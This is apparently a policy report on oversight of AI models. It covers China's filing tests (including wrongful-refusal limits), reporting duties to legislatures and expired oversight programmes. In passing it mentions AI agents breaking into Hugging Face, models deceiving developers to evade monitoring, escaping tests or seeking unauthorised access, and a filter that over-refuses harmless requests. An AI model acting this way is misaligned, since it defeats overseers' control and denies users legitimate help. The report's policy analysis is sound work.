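Guangzhou's municipal guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for filing a large model. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC and tests its own model. It then assembles documents including an assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company also creates test accounts with and without its additional moderation. AISI gets similar access when developers switch off their cyber filters.

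The provincial office then checks the documents and tests the model. If the office is dissatisfied, the company changes the model or the documents and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office passes the application to the CAC's national office, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A company that fails at this stage has to restart the filing. The guide mentions no deadline for either review.

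The lawyers told Bit Wise that a company may have to retrain its model several times, and that the regulator had outsourced some tests to agencies they could not identify. The lawyers disagreed about whether every province did its own testing. A company can always adjust its model and try again, so in a sense none ever fails, but some may spend a long time doing so.

Apps that call an already filed model need only register with the local office. According to the Guangzhou guide, they don't have to submit an assessment report.

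### What counts as a pass

Detailed requirements for a company's own tests first appeared in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. Providers had to assess their services and submit the report when filing (AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*). Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials use it in the filing process.

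A provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, beliefs and health, where an overcautious filter might refuse everything. The provider must update all three sets at least once a month.

To test the model, the provider randomly draws at least 1,000 questions from the main set for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark. It draws at least 300 from each of the other two sets. The table shows three attempts by a hypothetical model.

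| Test | Required | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers out of 1,000, marked by people | At least 900 | 931 | 926 | 929 |
| Safe answers out of 1,000, marked by software | At least 900 | 918 | 911 | 915 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should refuse | At least 285 | 294 | 281 | 288 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should answer | At most 15 | 24 | 9 | 13 |
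| Result | All four | Fails | Fails | Passes |

At first the filters are too strict, and the model refuses 8% of harmless questions. After the company loosens them, the model answers 19 questions it should have refused, four more than the limit. The third version passes. A model fails the assessment if it misses any one threshold.

Luck can also affect the result. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of harmless questions should fail, but it would pass on a random sample of 300 questions more than a quarter of the time. A company that tried three samples would probably get at least one pass. Because companies run these tests themselves, the officials' own tests are an important check.

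Those officials often expect more than the standard requires. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise cites advice from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase benefits from making the process sound hard, but a company facing an unpublished test has good reason to aim above the minimum.

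The standard also bars providers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". People must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

### What the tests look for

Eight of the 31 risks concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

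None of the 31 risks is about a model's ability to hack a network, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. A question about nerve agents might come under terrorism or prohibited content, but the test would check whether the answer was acceptable, not whether the instructions worked. TC260-003 did tell developers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, but it gave no details, and the draft national standard dropped the instruction. Bit Wise also points out that the draft's question-and-answer tests didn't require any attempt to jailbreak the model.

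Other Chinese documents have since treated these risks more seriously. In 2025 the government published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the framework proposes keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data and discusses loss of human control. The framework isn't binding, but Carnegie thought it might preview future standards.

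In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry released a new version of its safety benchmark with a much greater focus on frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In May the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. A mandatory safety standard for agents is also being prepared, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In November officials described plans for wider standards running from development to deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable.

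These efforts are separate from the filing standard. Until officials add such tests to the filing process, a company could pass with a model that is very good at hacking, as long as its answers are acceptable.

### A growing queue

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. Another 955 apps had used the easier registration route. The regulator accepted 446 filings in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The monthly average therefore rose from about 37 in 2025 to about 67 in September and October 2026.

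The number is this high because services must file if they are for public use, regardless of their capability. Mercedes-Benz, for example, had to file its in-car virtual assistant, which uses a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that several national authorities reviewed the assistant after the city recommended it. That seems like more scrutiny than a car assistant needed.

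The best recent figure for waiting time is from Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that the average had fallen from four months to two. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) attributes the drop to one-to-one guidance for companies. Other places may be slower, since Beijing has more filed models than any other city and so more practice. *CAC Filing System*, a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions updated in May 2026, estimates three to six months for a full filing, though consultants have a reason to stress the difficulty.

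Apple waited far longer, about a year and a half. It began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its AI service for phones, in early 2025, and the authorities paused their review that June, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. The filing was complete on 8 July 2026, as etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports. Apple's case isn't typical, because it is an American company that had to adapt its service to use Chinese partners' models, but it shows how long an approval can take when the authorities can pause their review.

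### What the public and legislators learn

The CAC publishes running totals and a list of the services that have passed. Apps must display the name and number of the filed model they use. Bit Wise found that the regulator did not publish failures and had not officially disclosed what its own tests contained. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure rate or tell whether a model passed easily or only after several attempts.

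The encyclopedia article *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* summarises provisions on complaints, inspections and penalties, but mentions no duty to report to the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. The Congress may hear about the scheme in other ways, as Beijing's city congress did in January 2026. The mayor told it that Beijing led the country in registered models, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). The mayor presented the number as an economic achievement, and it does not measure how well the tests work.

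Police inspections provide more useful evidence. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published the results of a year spent inspecting services that had already filed or registered. More than 60% of the companies had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data. One leading developer left the training of its outsourced data labellers entirely to suppliers, although the filing standard has detailed rules for this. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) quotes the ministry's conclusion that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety.

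The published accounts don't give the number of companies or explain how the police chose them, so the 60% figure may not apply to the whole industry. But it does suggest that paperwork is a weak part of the review. Bit Wise had already reported a claim that companies could hide non-compliant training data from the regulator, and officials who mostly see documents and a test account would struggle to notice this.

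### What other governments can learn from it

China's experience suggests that an approval requirement puts pressure on the government to work faster. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC couldn't keep up with filings and was considering the full procedure only for high-risk models. The agency's head promised that year to streamline the process and cut companies' costs, and Beijing later halved its average wait. The published figures don't show whether officials became more efficient or less thorough, which is a good reason to require any such programme to report failures and repeat tests as well as approvals.

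A two-month wait is about as long as the maximum review under the proposed American AI Security Act, but the Chinese scheme doesn't allow release by default when a review runs over time. The wait has not stopped China from producing the best open-weight models. But it may have discouraged smaller companies or led others to launch abroad first, and a list of successful filings can't show how often that happened.

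China's workload is not a guide to that of a programme limited to frontier models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover far fewer than 67 models a month, but each would need much more work, because full red-teaming takes weeks, whereas a panel of staff can mark 1,000 chatbot answers in a few days.

Updates could add to that work. The Chinese standard requires companies to repeat their own assessments after important updates, but the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October. Developers must have updated far more than one of the 1,112 services listed at the end of August. Some may have filed updated versions as new services, but most updates probably reach the public without another government review.

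The pass mark is also unsuitable for more serious risks, such as a model giving instructions for making a virus. A chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable when the worst of them is an insult or a false rumour that a moderator can delete, but a single good answer could be enough to help someone make a virus. A test for that risk has to find the most dangerous thing a model can do when a determined expert is pushing it, and an average over routine questions won't reveal that.

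However, the 300 questions that a model must answer are worth copying. A regulator that measures only refusals rewards filters that also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 did. A limit on wrongful refusals would give developers a reason to avoid blocking them.

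## What regular reporting to a legislature involves

Of the testing programmes now running, only the EU's comes with a clear legal duty to report to a legislature, and Article 112 of the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to include test results. Reporting duties are far more common outside AI, and the US Congress has created thousands of them, with mixed results. California and New York have recently included reporting duties in laws on frontier models.

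### The parts of a reporting duty

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) analyses the reporting requirements that Congress enacted in 2017 and 2018. Most specify who writes the report, who receives it, what it must contain, when it is due and whether it recurs. Some add rules on publication and classified material.

The author is most often a cabinet secretary, so when a testing body sits inside a department, the people who ran the tests usually don't control the final text. A draft from CAISI would pass through managers at NIST and the Commerce Department before the secretary signed it. If the draft recommended legislation, the White House budget office would normally review it too. Any of these readers could correct an error or remove something embarrassing, and Congress would see only the final version.

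A report addressed to "Congress" generally goes to one committee in each chamber. S. 2938 addresses its yearly plan this way, so the plan might reach the energy committees but not the intelligence committees. Most laws avoid this problem by naming the committees that should receive the report.

Some laws require only a "status update", while others list everything the report must contain. A list makes it harder for an agency to avoid an awkward subject, but every item adds work. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on work by John Johannes and Patrick Mullen, distinguishes descriptive reports on what an agency has done from plans, studies and notifications. S. 2938 mainly requires a plan, but a committee that wants to judge a testing programme first needs a descriptive report.

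A deadline on a fixed date is easy to check. But if Congress passes the law six months late, the agency has six months less to do the work, so many laws set the deadline at a certain time after enactment instead. Deadlines that depend on an event inside the agency, such as the end of a test, are the hardest to enforce because Congress may not know the event has happened.

Recurring reports are usually yearly or quarterly, though the intervals range from a month to five years. At the pace AISI estimated in 2026, the cyber capabilities of frontier models would grow eightfold between yearly reports. A yearly report can show whether a programme works, but it is too slow to warn anyone about a particular model.

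Many agencies don't have to publish a report unless the law requires it. If some of the material is secret, the law can require an unclassified report with a classified annex, so that members and staff without clearances can still read most of it.

A committee may hold a hearing on the report or ignore it. Congress can withhold money until a report is submitted, as it did when it let the Army spend only half its 2018 funds for upgrading M113 armoured vehicles until it submitted a strategy. Congress can also send a copy of the report to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit office, and require a review within a set time. A GAO review seems the better model for CAISI, because withholding half its small budget would hurt the testers even if their superiors had caused the delay.

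### Notices and briefings

A notice concerns a single event and arrives shortly before or after it. For example, a 2018 farm law requires the agriculture secretary to tell two committees at least 30 days before closing any field office of the Natural Resources Conservation Service. The committees can't veto the closure, but they have a month to object. A similar clause for CAISI would have given Congress a month's warning before the administration halted the centre's public reports.

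A legislature can require officials to report in spoken briefings. After the cargo ship *El Faro* sank, Congress required the head of the Coast Guard to brief two committees every year for three years on the safety measures the service had promised. Members can ask questions at a briefing, and officials may speak more freely than they would write. But a briefing may leave no written record for a later committee to compare with the next briefing, or for anyone outside the room to read.

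A testing programme needs incident notices, briefings and yearly reports. If a model escapes from a test in February, for example, Congress should get a notice that week and a briefing once investigators know more. The yearly report should then show how many other escapes, if any, happened that year.

### Thousands of duties and no full list

The Congressional Research Service found 3,359 reporting requirements in the laws of 2017 and 2018, or about 32 a week. More than half were in four spending and defence acts. The count is incomplete because it relied on keyword searches and covered only statutes, while many requests for reports appear in committee documents.

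Nobody has a complete list of the reports that Congress requires. In 1981 the GAO found it "virtually impossible" to count the requirements exactly. The House has kept a list since 1822, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it covers only reports owed to Congress as a whole. Most of the requirements in the earlier study named particular committees, so the House list omits the most common kind.

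No reliable overall figure exists for late or missing reports to Congress. An agency can miss a deadline without anyone in Congress noticing, especially if the member who asked for the report has left. A testing law could make missed deadlines easier to notice by requiring the agency to post each report's due date and delivery date on its website.

Congress has tried several times to reduce the number of reports it requires. The most sweeping attempt was the *Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995*. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Carl Levin said it would end or change more than 200 requirements and save staff time. The Act also set reports that agencies had to submit at regular intervals to expire four years after enactment, though they lapsed slightly later, on 15 May 2000. LLSDC's *Sources for Finding Mandated Reports to Congress by U.S. Federal Agencies*, a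 law librarians' guide, recommends searching the notes in the US Code for that date to find the reports that ended.

A general expiry date ends useful reports along with useless ones. Budget Counsel's *Title 31, U.S. Code (Selected)* notes that Congress later passed several laws to exempt reports that the laws' sponsors valued. One exemption, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *31 U.S.C. · Chapter 11*, dates from March 2004, almost four years after the expiry date.

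Choosing individual reports to end was more precise but achieved less. The president's 1997 budget listed over 400 reports as unnecessary or wasteful, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress*. A 1998 law ended 120 reporting requirements and modified 11.

A testing body's reporting duty should last as long as the programme, and the required contents of the reports should be reviewed every few years. If the duty expired first, officials could continue or stop testing models without telling Congress.

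The later Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act made reports easier to find by requiring agencies to send many of them to the Government Publishing Office, which puts them online. The office's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2024) defines a congressionally mandated report as one that a statute requires an agency to send to Congress or its committees. That definition would exclude the administration's answer to a senator's letter and a report required only by an executive order. Before the law passed, the Congressional Research Service warned that a collection of submitted reports would be of limited help in finding those that agencies never submitted.

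### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each require a state office to send the legislature a yearly report on frontier AI. Developers assess their own models and report serious incidents to that office. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026.

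| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly reports begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Author | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Recipients | The legislature and the governor | The governor, four party leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of two committees |
| Contents | Anonymous, combined information on critical safety incidents | The same, plus other relevant safety information, recent developments and any recommended changes to the law |
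| Developer's deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Developer's summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the office accepts |

California requires two other yearly reports. The attorney general reports anonymous totals on whistleblowers' disclosures, and the Department of Technology advises on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The second report is a sensible answer to a problem in S. 2938, whose definition would be slow to correct.

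Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each office decides what to leave out, and neither law provides for an outside check. The incident reports and internal-risk summaries that the yearly report draws on are exempt from public records laws. California's officials may choose to pass individual incident reports to the legislature, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks.

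Combining the incidents will also hide a lot, because there may be very few of them. In a year with only one, the office can't give a meaningful total, so it must either describe the incident or say almost nothing about it. If it describes the incident, readers will probably guess the company.

The definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that there may be none to report. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the laws set the same high threshold of casualties or damage for that risk as the FRONTIER Act. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no deaths or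 injuries were reported. Unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in this way, the company could argue that the break-in doesn't qualify. California's first report could then omit the best-known AI accident of 2026.

New York has more scope to correct this because its office can write rules, a broad power that California's office lacks. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these rules could include further reporting after an incident.

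Neither law expressly requires the office to publish its yearly report. New York's law also exempts from disclosure "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity". In context, this probably means incident reports and risk summaries, but a cautious official could also apply it to the yearly report. Each state could resolve this by adding a sentence to its law that requires publication.

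Finance.ua reports that New York has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the RAISE Act, slightly more than CAISI's regular appropriation. Large developers must contribute to the running costs of the state's office, DIGIT. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, DIGIT will also review developers' safety frameworks with a new university centre that can evaluate models independently. If the centre does test models, DIGIT could include the results in its yearly report without a change to the law.

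### Federal threats to the state reports

The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since before either reporting duty began. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists the task force's planned arguments, including that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal rules override them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (April 2026) described the California and New York laws as possible prime targets.

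That month, the Justice Department instead joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May before any court ruled. Press accounts up to early December mention no federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. New York has continued preparing for the RAISE Act. Large developers must register by 1 January, and on 17 November the state's attorney general created a unit to enforce the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

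Congress could damage the reports more than the courts could, perhaps without intending to. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state requirements to report incidents, and those incident reports supply the material for the yearly reports. Lori Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state rules in place. If the revision kept the July bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, New York's deadline would match it, and California's 15-day deadline would probably be overridden.

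Both states also let their offices accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's own. In New York, a developer using this option must still send copies of its incident reports to the state office. California's law has no such requirement, so its office could receive nothing to put in its yearly report even if companies complied with the federal rule.

### Notices to ten members of Congress

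The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a bill that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would give AI developers seven days to report certain incidents and capabilities to the Commerce Department. The department would then inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. The commerce secretary would decide which models and developers the bill covers.

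If a developer discovered a problem on 1 March, it would have to report it by 8 March, and the department would have to inform the ten members by 7 April. If the report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to inform the members, so they would hear by 10 March. The secretary would also have to set a shorter deadline for the developer in such cases.

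The bill covers far more than the state laws. A developer would have to report a model that could help people carry out serious cyberattacks or make biological weapons, even if nobody had used it that way. This requirement would probably have covered OpenAI's Astra model, whose hacking ability the company confirmed before release. Developers would also have to report near misses in which luck, rather than their safeguards, prevented serious harm.

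However, one category is too broad because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. It includes any behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access. An AI agent that tried a blocked command during routine office work might qualify. With millions of agents in use, the ten members could receive so many notices that they stopped reading them. Congress could amend the bill to let the secretary send minor cases as quarterly totals.

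The list of recipients also omits the senior minority members of the committees, though it includes the minority leader of each chamber. Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, would therefore not have received a notice in 2026. New York's list is better because it includes both parties on each committee.

The bill requires the secretary only to "inform" the members. It does not specify what the secretary must tell them or require written notice. It does not require a yearly report either, so nobody would have to total the incidents. PYMNTS reports that Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism, and it would work reasonably well as one. But Congress would not learn from it whether a testing programme had looked for the problem, missed it or lacked access to the model.

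Companies' reports would be exempt from disclosure, and no government could use the information to regulate the companies or penalise them for the incident itself. Agencies could still use it to respond to a danger. These protections should encourage honest reporting, though an agency might struggle to write a better safety rule if it had learned of the problem from one of these reports.

In July, the bill had one sponsor and no reported committee action, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Like the other federal bills, it will lapse on 3 January.

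### Are yearly reports worth the trouble?

Congress can already hold hearings and demand documents, and it will probably do more of both next year. Lau and colleagues report that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. But Congress can't subpoena figures that nobody recorded. If the law requires a yearly count of the models a developer refused to hand over, officials have to keep that count from the start. Future members can then compare one year with another, even if everyone who passed the law has left.

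Reporting duties can also help legislators reach agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that members who disagree about giving officials a power may compromise by requiring officials to report each time they use it. The danger is that members approve a power they distrust and then never read the reports.

Reports often become routine. An office can satisfy the law by copying last year's text and changing the dates. The best remedy is to require comparable figures and an explanation of any large change, followed by a hearing with the head of the testing body. De Mooy proposes further steps for reviews under Order 14409. If an agency failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general (an internal watchdog). It would also keep a public log of any waivers or extensions. These steps would at least make a missing report visible.

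Softening is a greater risk for CAISI, given what the White House did to its publications in 2026. The law could require the head of the testing body to send the report to Congress and the department at the same time. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the US tax agency, already sends yearly reports to Congress without prior review by the agency, the Treasury or the White House budget office. A testing report would still need a security check, but the law could limit reviewers to removing classified material and require them to list what they removed. A president could still dismiss the author, but concealing a bad year this way would be harder if the GAO received the underlying records.

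Dangerous details can go in a secret annex so that the rest of the report can be published. An attacker could use a description of a jailbreak that still works, but would learn little from the fact that testers found six jailbreaks and developers fixed four. Some details become safe to publish over time, so the annex could give a date for reconsidering each secret passage, such as six months after the developer fixes the flaw.

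Writing reports for Congress would take time that a small staff could otherwise spend testing. But at CAISI's pace of about two evaluations a month, a log of the year's work would have only about 24 entries. If staff filled it in as they went, much of the report would be ready by December. Congress could also reduce the burden by accepting one report for all the interested committees and paying for the person who compiles it.

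### A model yearly report

The head of the testing body would write this report and send it to both parties on the relevant committees early each year, before the committees decide on funding. The classified annex would hold secrets about weapons and cyberattacks. Commercial secrets need a separate confidential annex, because information can be sensitive for a company without being classified.

| Section | Contents | Can it be public? |
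|---|---|---|
| 1. Models tested | Name, developer, type of test, and dates of request, access and completion | Yes for released models. Unreleased models go in the confidential annex, with a public total |
| 2. Access | What the testers asked for, what they received, and any refusals or delays | Yes, except for commercial details |
| 3. Methods and limits | Types of test, time and computing power used, and signs that models recognised the tests | Yes in outline. Questions and attack methods go in the classified annex |
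| 4. Results | Findings for each type of risk, compared with the previous year | Broad findings only. Details that could help an attacker go in the classified annex |
| 5. Weaknesses | Number found, fixed and still open, and how long fixes took | Numbers only. Open weaknesses go in an annex |
| 6. Effects on releases | Safeguards added, launches delayed or restricted, and who made the decision | Yes, once the model is public |
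| 7. Missed tests | Models released untested or before testing finished, with reasons | Yes |
| 8. Incidents | Accidents involving tested models, including any the testers caused | Yes in summary, with technical details in an annex |
| 9. Staff and money | Spending, vacancies, contractors and conflicts of interest | Yes, except for names that need protection |
| 10. Interference | Findings or publications that officials changed, delayed or stopped, and their reasons | Yes, with any classified reasons in an annex |
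| 11. Recommendations | Proposed changes, and what happened to last year's proposals | Yes |
| 12. Withheld material | Number of passages removed, the grounds, and when officials will reconsider them | Yes |

Sections 2, 7 and 10 deserve the most legal protection because they are the ones a developer or an administration would most want to leave out. They also contain little that would help an attacker. If a company gave testers two days with a model instead of the three weeks they requested, the public report could include this without revealing anything about how the model works.

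## What happened when other oversight programmes reached their expiry dates

Unlike a yearly report, which a legislature can leave unread, an expiry date takes effect even if nobody acts. No programme for testing frontier models has reached its expiry date yet, so the evidence has to come from older programmes, whose outcomes vary widely. Congress let a chemical security programme lapse even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but it has renewed the fees that pay for drug reviews six times.

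### A chemical security programme that never came back

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, required sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to guard against theft and attack. The Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran the programme. *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) reports that the programme screened more than 40,000 sites and classed 3,200 as high-risk. Those sites had to write security plans, which inspectors checked.

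CFATS had operated under short deadlines for most of its existence. For eight years it depended on yearly spending bills, and a 2019 U.S. House of Representatives hearing was told that this made it hard to keep staff or plan ahead. A 2014 law authorised the programme for several years, but Congress then had to extend it three more times between January 2019 and July 2020, according to CISA. One extension, in a pandemic relief act, lasted four months. The last ran to 27 July 2023.

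The day before that deadline, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked quick passage of a two-year renewal, and the Senate left for its summer break. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) summarises his complaint that the programme burdened businesses and duplicated other agencies' work. The second point had some support, as the GAO had compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes in 2021 and found some duplicate requirements in six of them. It had also found gaps, because the law exempted certain facilities.

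Paul offered to let the renewal pass if it included an amendment against duplicative programmes. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) predicted that Congress would probably renew the chemical security programme by September. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that it is still lapsed more than three years later.

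Inspections stopped at once. CISA had been making about 160 a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them. At those rates, it would have made about 6,400 more inspections by the end of November 2026 and found gaps in over 2,000 of them. Sites may still follow their old plans, but nobody checks whether they do.

Checks against the terrorist watchlist also ended, and companies can't replace them because only the government has the list. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that the programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or around $300,000 for each match. Being on the list doesn't prove that someone planned an attack, so the 13 matches are weak evidence of attacks prevented. But the checks were cheap, and both CISA officials and the companies that GAO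 interviewed considered losing them the most serious result of the lapse. GAO recommended a voluntary replacement, which the department rejected.

The effect on staff took longer. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported in 2023 that roughly 100 inspectors had moved to ChemLock, a voluntary advice programme. CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security fourteen months after the lapse, but 52 a year after that. GAO attributes the fall to the general staff cuts of 2025, so the expiry date alone does not explain it. However, the lapse gave budget officials a reason to cut. The administration's 2026 budget proposal, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), would have cut $40 million and 178 posts "due to the sunsetting" of the programme, and ended ChemLock too.

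CISA has never assessed how the lapse of CFATS affected security. GAO tried to examine the old inspection data but found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. Congress would therefore have less evidence now than it had in 2023 for judging whether the programme was worth its cost. An AI testing programme could lose its records in the same way unless the law required someone to preserve them.

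### Cyber threat sharing, a few months at a time

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share details of cyber threats with the government or one another. It also keeps what they share out of freedom-of-information releases. Congress set it to expire after ten years, partly so that legislators would reconsider how much protection companies should have.

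The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired on 30 September 2025, as the government shut down. Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only until 30 January 2026, and it lapsed again for a few days. The next extension, signed on 3 February, covered both gaps retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that had shared information in October 2025 therefore regained its legal protection, but it couldn't have counted on that when it shared.

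The lapse does not seem to have cut the flow of threat information by anything close to the 80 to 90% that one congressional staff member had earlier said was possible. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, repeats that forecast. A month into the first lapse, a senior CISA official said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). The official wanted Congress to renew the law and so had little reason to play down the harm.

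Companies became more careful about sharing information on cyber threats. They had previously shared most of it without asking a lawyer about each item, but Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) found that legal teams now joined those decisions and slowed them down. Two security companies, CrowdStrike and Halcyon, promised to keep sharing quickly, but FDD (2026), a think tank, notes that some firms would not say what they would do. According to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), the security chief of a group that shares threat information among health organisations also reported less willingness to share information with the government.

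These are impressions, since nobody has published a count of what companies shared before and during the lapse. They suggest a moderate slowdown that varied from firm to firm. A longer lapse might have done more damage, because habits and personal contacts can substitute for a law only temporarily. Short renewals are also a problem, and Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that a company that had stopped sharing might not think it worth starting again for two months.

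Rand Paul has again been the obstacle to a long renewal. He now chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law and wants changes to protect free speech. The White House and most of the industry want a ten-year renewal without conditions. In September 2026 Congress postponed the decision again in a stopgap spending law (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). The current deadline, 11 December, is the law's fourth in less than fifteen months.

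The House's version of the annual defence bill would renew the cyber sharing law to 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the renewal would also define AI in the law and update the procedures for sharing. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senate majority leader John Thune began preparing a government funding package that may include the defence bill. If the defence bill is left out of the package, the law will probably either get another short extension or lapse for a third time.

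CNAS concludes that the expiry date has produced uncertainty but no reliable reform, and would prefer a permanent law. This fairly describes the past year, but it is less convincing as an argument against every expiry date, because Congress had ten years to prepare and left most of the work until the end.

### Section 702 and the value of a deadline

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection also picks up messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search. Congress enacted the section in 2008 and has always given it an end date. The table shows what followed each date.

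| Deadline | What Congress did | Main changes to the law |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | Renewed it for five years | None |
| End of 2017 | Renewed it for six years in January 2018, after a short extension | The FBI needs a court order to read search results in some criminal cases unconnected to national security |
| End of 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in a defence act, then renewed it for two years | Supervisors or lawyers must approve FBI searches for Americans; a ban, with exceptions, on searches made only to find evidence of a crime |
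| 20 April 2026 | Passed two short extensions, then let it lapse on 12 June | None so far |

The second and third deadlines led to real debates and some reform. The 2018 court-order rule was nearly useless, since the FBI has hardly ever sought such an order. The 2024 rules were stronger. By the government's count, FBI searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 5,500 in 2024. But a much larger fall, from around 3 million in 2021, came before the 2024 law, after the FBI changed its search systems and internal rules. The approaching deadline may have encouraged those changes, though criticism from the surveillance court and the FBI's own auditors would probably have led to some of them anyway.

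Deadlines can also help people who want wider powers. The 2024 renewal let the government compel more kinds of companies to help. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

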